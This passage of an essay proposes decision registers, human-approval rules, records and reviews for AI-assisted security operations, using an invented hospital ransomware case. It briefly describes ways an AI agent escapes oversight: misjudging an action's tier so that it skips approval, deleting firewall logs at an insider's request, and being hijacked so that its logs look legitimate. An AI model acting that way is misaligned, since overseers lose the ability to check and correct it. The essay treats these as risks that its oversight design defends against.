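Suppose that at 02:00 an AI system reports probable ransomware on a hospital's medicines server, which holds the drug charts for every ward, and proposes isolating it from the network. The wards print their charts each evening, so nurses can manage without the server for a few hours, though more slowly and with more risk of mistakes. (The hospital and its figures are invented.)

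The hospital settled some of the relevant decisions long before that night.

| Decision | Who decides | Who may override | Time allowed | If nobody acts | Record | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection threshold | Head of detection | Security chief | Renew every 3 months | Security chief must set it within a week | Expected misses and false alarms | Audit committee |
| Rules for closing alerts | SOC manager | Security chief | Renew every 3 months | Rule lapses, and people read those alerts | Rule, version, expected misses | Outside analyst, from a random sample |
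| List of servers and their uses | Infrastructure manager | Head of clinical systems | Confirm every 90 days | Software can't act alone on unconfirmed servers | Who checked, and when | Internal audit |
| Software's limits and defaults | Chief operating officer | Chief executive | Renew every year | Limits lapse, and every action needs approval | Reasons, and the harms compared | Board |

The rest fall to whoever is on duty.

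| Decision | Who decides | Who may override | Time allowed | If nobody acts | Record | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software, at the set threshold | Duty officer can raise an alarm herself | Seconds | No alert | Score and inputs | SOC manager |
| Validate | Duty officer | On-call manager | 5 minutes | Request goes forward as unconfirmed | Evidence she opened | SOC manager |
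| Propose | Software | Duty officer can choose another response | Seconds | Written playbook applies | Options rejected | SOC manager |
| Decide whether to isolate | Duty officer | Clinical site manager, for patient safety | Until 02:10, then on-call manager until 02:15 | A script isolates the server | Choice and reason | Independent panel |
| Act | Script | Duty officer can reconnect | 1 minute | Engineer unplugs the server | Time, and what else stopped | Head of clinical systems |
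| Notify outsiders | Security chief | Chief executive | 12 hours | Deputy sends a short notice | What, to whom and when | Audit committee |

Fifteen minutes is about half the average time that the criminal intruders in CrowdStrike's data took to spread. Some took less than a minute, so the hospital's pre-authorised limits also let the software cut the server's connection to the backups at 02:00 without human approval.

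The chief operating officer used the referral threshold formula, *F* / (*F* + *M*), to choose what happens at 02:15 if nobody answers. She judged that losing the medicines server to ransomware would be nine times as bad as isolating it unnecessarily, so isolation is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above 10%. Past alerts of this type have been right 60% of the time, so that server is isolated by default. For the server that runs patient monitors, she judged unnecessary isolation to be twice as bad as the attack. This makes the threshold about 67%, so that server stays connected.

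National cyber agencies might object to the script. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, says organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its advice that people should approve actions "where the cost of error is high, such as system resets". The hospital follows this advice in part, because its AI agent only proposes isolation and an ordinary script with a fixed rule carries it out. But if nobody answers, the script still isolates a clinical server without anyone's approval at the time, and the chief operating officer should be ready to defend that.

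*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) proposes a simpler scheme with three tiers. Lookups need no approval, reversible containment needs an analyst's countersignature, and containment with side effects needs a named person's approval and a written justification. But the main AI agent decides which tier an action belongs to, so an agent that misjudges an action could skip the approval meant to catch the mistake. Dykstra argues that accountable people should settle in advance which actions need review. At the hospital, any action on a server marked "clinical" needs approval, however the agent classifies the action. Safety therefore depends on an accurate server list, as it depended on an accurate target database at Minab.

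### Who answers for what

Suppose the duty officer approves the isolation at 02:06 and the server turns out to be healthy. An overnight job was encrypting old archives, which can look like ransomware. If her screen linked to a maintenance calendar that listed the job, she has to explain why she didn't check it. If nobody had entered the job, the infrastructure manager answers for the missing entry. If a nurse then gives a wrong dose from an out-of-date printed chart, whoever is in charge of the printed charts has to explain why it wasn't current.

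If she refuses and the ransomware has encrypted forty servers by morning, she answers for the refusal, but reviewers should judge it by what she could have known at 02:06. For example, the site manager may have told her that pharmacists needed ten more minutes to prepare urgent drugs. If he had instead overruled her approval, he would answer for that decision. The hospital also makes every refusal expire after fifteen minutes, when the request returns with any new evidence. Without that rule, one refusal made by a tired person could stand all night, and whoever designed the register would have to explain why.

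If the duty officer never sees the request, it passes to the on-call manager and then to the script. She is accountable if she slept through a ringing phone, but if her office has no phone signal, the SOC manager who gave her the office is accountable instead. The chief operating officer is accountable for the isolation at 02:15 because she chose the default. She would be equally accountable for the encrypted servers if she had made waiting the default.

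She can estimate how often this will happen. If the duty officer has a 90% chance of answering in time and the on-call manager has an 80% chance, about 2% of requests will expire, or four a year out of 200. That assumes the two fail independently. If both phones rely on the hospital's own network, the ransomware could disable both at once.

When the software acts within its limits, nobody on shift has made a decision. If cutting the connection at 02:00 ruined the nightly backup and lost a day's records, the chief operating officer would have to justify the limit that allowed it, even if she had set it carefully. If the software exceeded its limits, the engineer who was supposed to enforce them, and possibly the vendor, would have to explain why.

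The most important decision may also have come days earlier. Ransomware often follows quieter activity, so the software may have closed an alert about the same server on Tuesday. If so, the SOC manager who signed the rule that closed it has to account for the closure, even if everyone responded well at 02:00.

Something similar happened at Ireland's health service, the HSE, in 2021. An employee opened a malicious file in March, and on 31 March the antivirus software on that computer detected two well-known attack tools but didn't block them because it was set only to monitor. On 13 May the antivirus provider emailed the HSE's security team about threats, some of them six days old, on at least 16 systems, and the team had the servers restarted. The ransomware ran early the next morning, and hospitals across the country cancelled appointments. PwC's independent review, which the HSE published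 that December, found that no single senior person was responsible for cybersecurity. A register might not have stopped the attack, but it would have required someone to sign for leaving the antivirus in monitoring mode.

### When it is fair to name someone

An institution should name a person in the register only if that person has the authority, information, time and competence to make the decision, and a working way to stop the action.

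The duty officer has authority if she can isolate a clinical server, or refuse to, without risking her job if she makes a reasonable mistake. She has the information if she can see which wards depend on the server and can open the evidence behind the AI's summary. Ten minutes may be enough time for one request, but if three arrive together she has three minutes and twenty seconds for each. She is competent if she has recently practised this decision, including cases in which the AI was wrong.

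An institution can easily overlook the need for a working way to stop the action, because a button on a screen looks like one. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which sets technology standards for Australia's government, expects authorised staff to be able to pause or stop an agent. But according to the Australian-led guidance, a system that checks permissions only at start-up may keep relying on outdated ones. The hospital should therefore test the button while the system is running, ideally with its network disconnected.

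Dykstra gives a similar list (authority, evidence, time and a usable interface) and calls a person who lacks them a "liability sink". His example is an operator under time pressure who gets an "approve" button and a generated summary but cannot see the evidence or the alternatives.

Naming such a person makes her a scapegoat because it changes who gets the blame without changing what she can do. It may also make the next incident more likely. If the hospital saves money by having one officer cover three sites, and she takes the blame when a request expires, the managers who could hire a second officer have less reason to do so. When a condition is missing, the register should name the person who could supply it. For example, until the duty officer has access to the list of dependent wards, the head of clinical systems should answer for isolation decisions that go wrong because the officer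 didn't have the list.

### What the record must contain

Reviewers can apply these tests only if they can reconstruct the decision. The record for the medicines server might look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the system saw | 4,100 files changed in three minutes; maintenance calendar unavailable |
| What it suppressed | Two alerts about the same server, closed on Tuesday under rule 14 |
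| What it proposed | Isolation; it rejected watching for ten more minutes |
| Version and settings | Versions of the model, instructions and rules; threshold; permissions |
| What the officer saw | A saved copy of her screen, and the evidence she opened |
| Her decision and reason | Approved at 02:06: "Calendar is down, can't rule out an attack" |
| Who disagreed | Site manager asked for ten minutes |

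Ordinary logs contain much less. *Brain API* (2026) describes software that checks an AI agent's requests against policy, and compares its decision records with the log of a standard checker. Of six questions an auditor might ask, the decision record alone was enough to answer all six, and the log alone was enough to answer two. For example, the log didn't show which alternatives the system had considered, or let anyone verify the decision afterwards. The same people designed the software and chose the questions, and they did not test it in security operations, so the size of the gap means little. But an inquiry into the hospital would want exactly the information that the log lacked.

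*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that records should include rejected plans. It assigns developers to build the logging, deployers to configure and protect it, and whoever runs a system of several agents to keep the agents' records consistent. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds dissenting views to the record and has an auditor check that approval came before the action. An approval given at 02:20 for an isolation that took place at 02:15 would fail this check.

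The AI agent must not be able to change the record. In a hypothetical example from the Australian-led guidance, an agent with permission to install updates deletes the firewall logs because a malicious insider asked it to "clean up". The guidance also warns that an attacker who takes over a trusted agent leaves logs that look legitimate. Giving each agent a separate identity at least shows which actions were an agent's. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish people's activity from that of AI agents.

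Keeping a record of every closed alert is usually inexpensive. If software closes 9,500 alerts a day and each needs two kilobytes for its score and the rule that closed it, a year's records come to about seven gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Privacy is a bigger difficulty, since full records would include patients' details. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests giving each role only the part of the record it needs. An auditor would see versions, permissions and overrides, while a patient would see only the action that affected her, the stated reason, who was responsible and how to seek a remedy.

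### Contracts that say what a tool doesn't check

Staff at Centcom reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence, which Palantir said wasn't its job. A buyer can reduce the risk of such a misunderstanding by requiring the vendor to list in the contract what the tool does not check. For the hospital, this might include whether the server list is current, whether maintenance is under way, and which patients depend on a server. The register then needs to name someone who will do each check, or who accepts in writing that nobody will.

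The duty officer is unlikely to read the contract during a night shift, so the same limits should appear on her screen. For each check, the screen should distinguish "found no problem" from "didn't check". *When Agents Act Unwatched* similarly says that a system should never call something "verified" without showing who verified it, on what evidence, and how independent they were of the agent that acted.

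The contract should also require the vendor to announce changes to the model or a default threshold in advance, tell all customers when the filter misses an attack on any of them, hand over logs quickly after an incident, and allow tests with planted errors. Vendors may charge more for these terms or refuse them, especially if the customer is small. A refusal is still useful, because the buyer then knows which checks it must do itself. National Law Review's summary of the NIST draft supports AI-specific contract terms in general and recommends including key suppliers in incident planning, but it doesn't mention a list of what the tool leaves unchecked.

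### A route for disagreement

People have often had the right answer but no good way to use it to change the decision, like the captain of USS *Sides* in 1988 and the analyst who noticed the changes at Minab.

People who disagree with a decision need to be able to appeal to someone senior to the person who made it, and that senior person needs a deadline to reply. At the hospital, any analyst or nurse who thinks an isolation is a mistake can call the on-call manager, who must answer within five minutes and record the reason. For slower decisions, such as closing the file on a threatening user, a reviewer who disagrees could demand a second opinion from someone who hasn't seen the first. The institution should track how often dissenters were right, because a person who objects to everything will sometimes be right by luck.

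A warning may not lead to adequate action even when it reaches the right person. The US State Department has had a formal Dissent Channel since 1971. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and to urge a faster evacuation. The message reached the secretary of state, but Kabul fell a month later with the evacuation far from complete. The channel still left a record of who had received the warning and when, which showed whom to ask about the response.

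### Reviewing what nearly went wrong

Most institutions investigate only after harm, so they review almost no withheld warnings. The register should require a review after certain events, whether or not anyone was harmed. At the hospital, these events are an expired request, an action outside the limits, a dissent that proved correct, and a closed alert that turned out to be a real attack.

In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976, and the US regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. A separate board investigates accidents, and American law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. These protections encourage people to talk, but they can also make it harder for victims to hold anyone to account. An institution that copies them should still give victims the facts and shouldn't protect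 reckless conduct or concealment.

Independent review is harder to arrange in security. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board while it was investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. A hospital could ask another hospital's security chief to lead its reviews, alongside a clinician and a patient representative. The three would report to the hospital's board rather than to the managers who signed the register.

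Reviews of withheld warnings also have to guard against hindsight. Suppose a company didn't report a user who later attacked someone. A review panel could put his file among twenty similar ones from people who did nothing, remove the outcomes and any details that would identify him, and ask four readers, working independently, to each pick the three users they would report. A reader choosing at random would pick him one time in seven, and the chance of four such readers all picking him would be about one in 2,400. If all four readers picked him, the company would have to explain why its own staff had missed what stood out to others. If none did, the original decision may have been reasonable.

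### Measures and how they mislead

The board will want some numbers, and each of the obvious ones can look good for bad reasons.

| Measure | A good sign if | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | People reject some bad advice | They may be rejecting good advice |
| Planted errors caught | Most are caught | Staff learn to recognise the fakes |
| Requests that expired unanswered | Few expire | Longer deadlines or careless clicking also reduce them |
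| Time to answer | Urgent requests get quick answers | The quickest answer is an unread approval |
| Near misses reported | Staff keep reporting them | A fall may mean that people are afraid to report |
| Real attacks among closed alerts | Sampling finds few | Reviewers can miss the attack too |

Override rate is probably the easiest metric to collect, and Koch and Wellbrock include it among the things a company should measure. But it doesn't show whether an analyst overrides the right recommendations. An AI system might make 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A careful analyst who overrides exactly those 50 has the same 5% override rate as a bored one who overrides 50 at random and, on average, catches only two or three of the errors.

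An institution can distinguish the two by planting errors, but the results are unreliable when it plants only a few. An analyst who catches 16 out of 20 scores 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so it would be unfair to discipline her for scoring below a colleague who caught 18.

Sampling closed alerts takes more work and is probably more valuable, because it can reveal attacks that nobody knows about. In the earlier example of a busy SOC, one in a thousand closed alerts was a real attack. If analysts there re-examined 100 randomly chosen closed alerts a day, the sample would include a real attack about once every ten days. At ten minutes per alert, this would take about two full-time analysts. If they found no attacks in 3,000 alerts, the SOC could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand closed alerts was a real attack, but only if the reviewers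 recognise every attack they see. Hiding the AI's verdict from reviewers should help them do so.

Dykstra suggests measuring how quickly an institution notices that something it relied on is no longer true. For example, an auditor could quietly change a test server's use and time how long the software keeps permission to act on it without human approval. The hospital's register allows up to 90 days, and such a test might show that this is far too long.

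### What anyone has tested

Nobody seems to have tested a complete decision register in a working security team or warning office. The closest published design is a search system that De La Cruz and colleagues developed using design science, in which researchers build something to solve an organisation's problem and then evaluate it. The system records each search from the request to the analyst's conclusion, which helps a reviewer tell whether the AI planned badly, a control failed or the tool didn't suit the work. They would also block a wider rollout if an owner or escalation path is missing.

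They have planned an evaluation but not yet run it. It would start with offline tests and closed cases, then move through simulated attacks and supervised use to limited live operation. It would compare the design with analysts working alone, a fixed library of searches, and AI without such controls. It would also remove one safeguard at a time to see what gets worse. They exclude device isolation, which they think needs separate rules, so their work supports the hospital's record-keeping more than its decision at 02:00.

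Some parts of the register have experimental support. Skitka's flight-simulator experiment is a reason to state what each person answers for, such as accuracy instead of speed. Bono's phishing trial is good evidence that naming a reviewer isn't enough to prevent missed attacks. The HSE and Minab cases show that decisions without a clear owner can go badly wrong, but they can't show that an owner would have prevented the harm. Support for the conditions of fair naming, the contract terms, expiring rules and dissent routes comes mostly from argument and from practice in other fields.

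A direct test wouldn't be very hard. Researchers could give registers to a randomly chosen half of a group of hospitals and run unannounced night drills in all of them. If 60% of drills ended in a sound decision without a register and 85% with one, about fifty drills in each half would probably be enough to detect the difference.

### Slowness, paperwork and secrecy

Most of the work on the register is done before an attack, and at 02:00 the duty officer needs only the row for isolating a server. A security chief might still reasonably worry about time, because approval can take up to fifteen minutes. If drills show that ransomware would encrypt the server in five minutes, the hospital should shorten the deadline or widen the software's limits. A small clinic can't afford two analysts to check closed alerts, but it could manage a register that covers only closing alerts, isolating machines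 and telling patients.

The worry that the register will become mere paperwork is harder to answer, because people can sign it every quarter without reading it. A signed register could then reassure everyone without making anyone safer, which is what Ben Green fears from human oversight. Dykstra adds that fear of liability gives institutions a reason to record less of what they don't know. Unannounced drills might fix this where more forms won't, because someone who has signed a row without reading it will struggle to respond when called. The hospital could treat any row untested for a year as blank, so that the software loses any permission that depended on it. If drill results haven't improved after a year with the register, the hospital should drop the register and spend the money on staff.

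An intelligence service has good reason not to publish its register, since an adversary who knew the warning threshold could try to stay below it. But the service should still keep a register and show it to an inspector with the right clearance. The inspector should be able to pick rows at random, see the records behind them and question the people named. She should also be able to pull the reports that the software ranked lowest, where a missed warning is most likely to be. The public would still have to trust her judgement, and the service could still refuse to confirm what it knew about a particular threat. But the service could publish how many rows have no owner, how many requests expired and how many withheld warnings the inspector examined, without revealing a threshold or a source.
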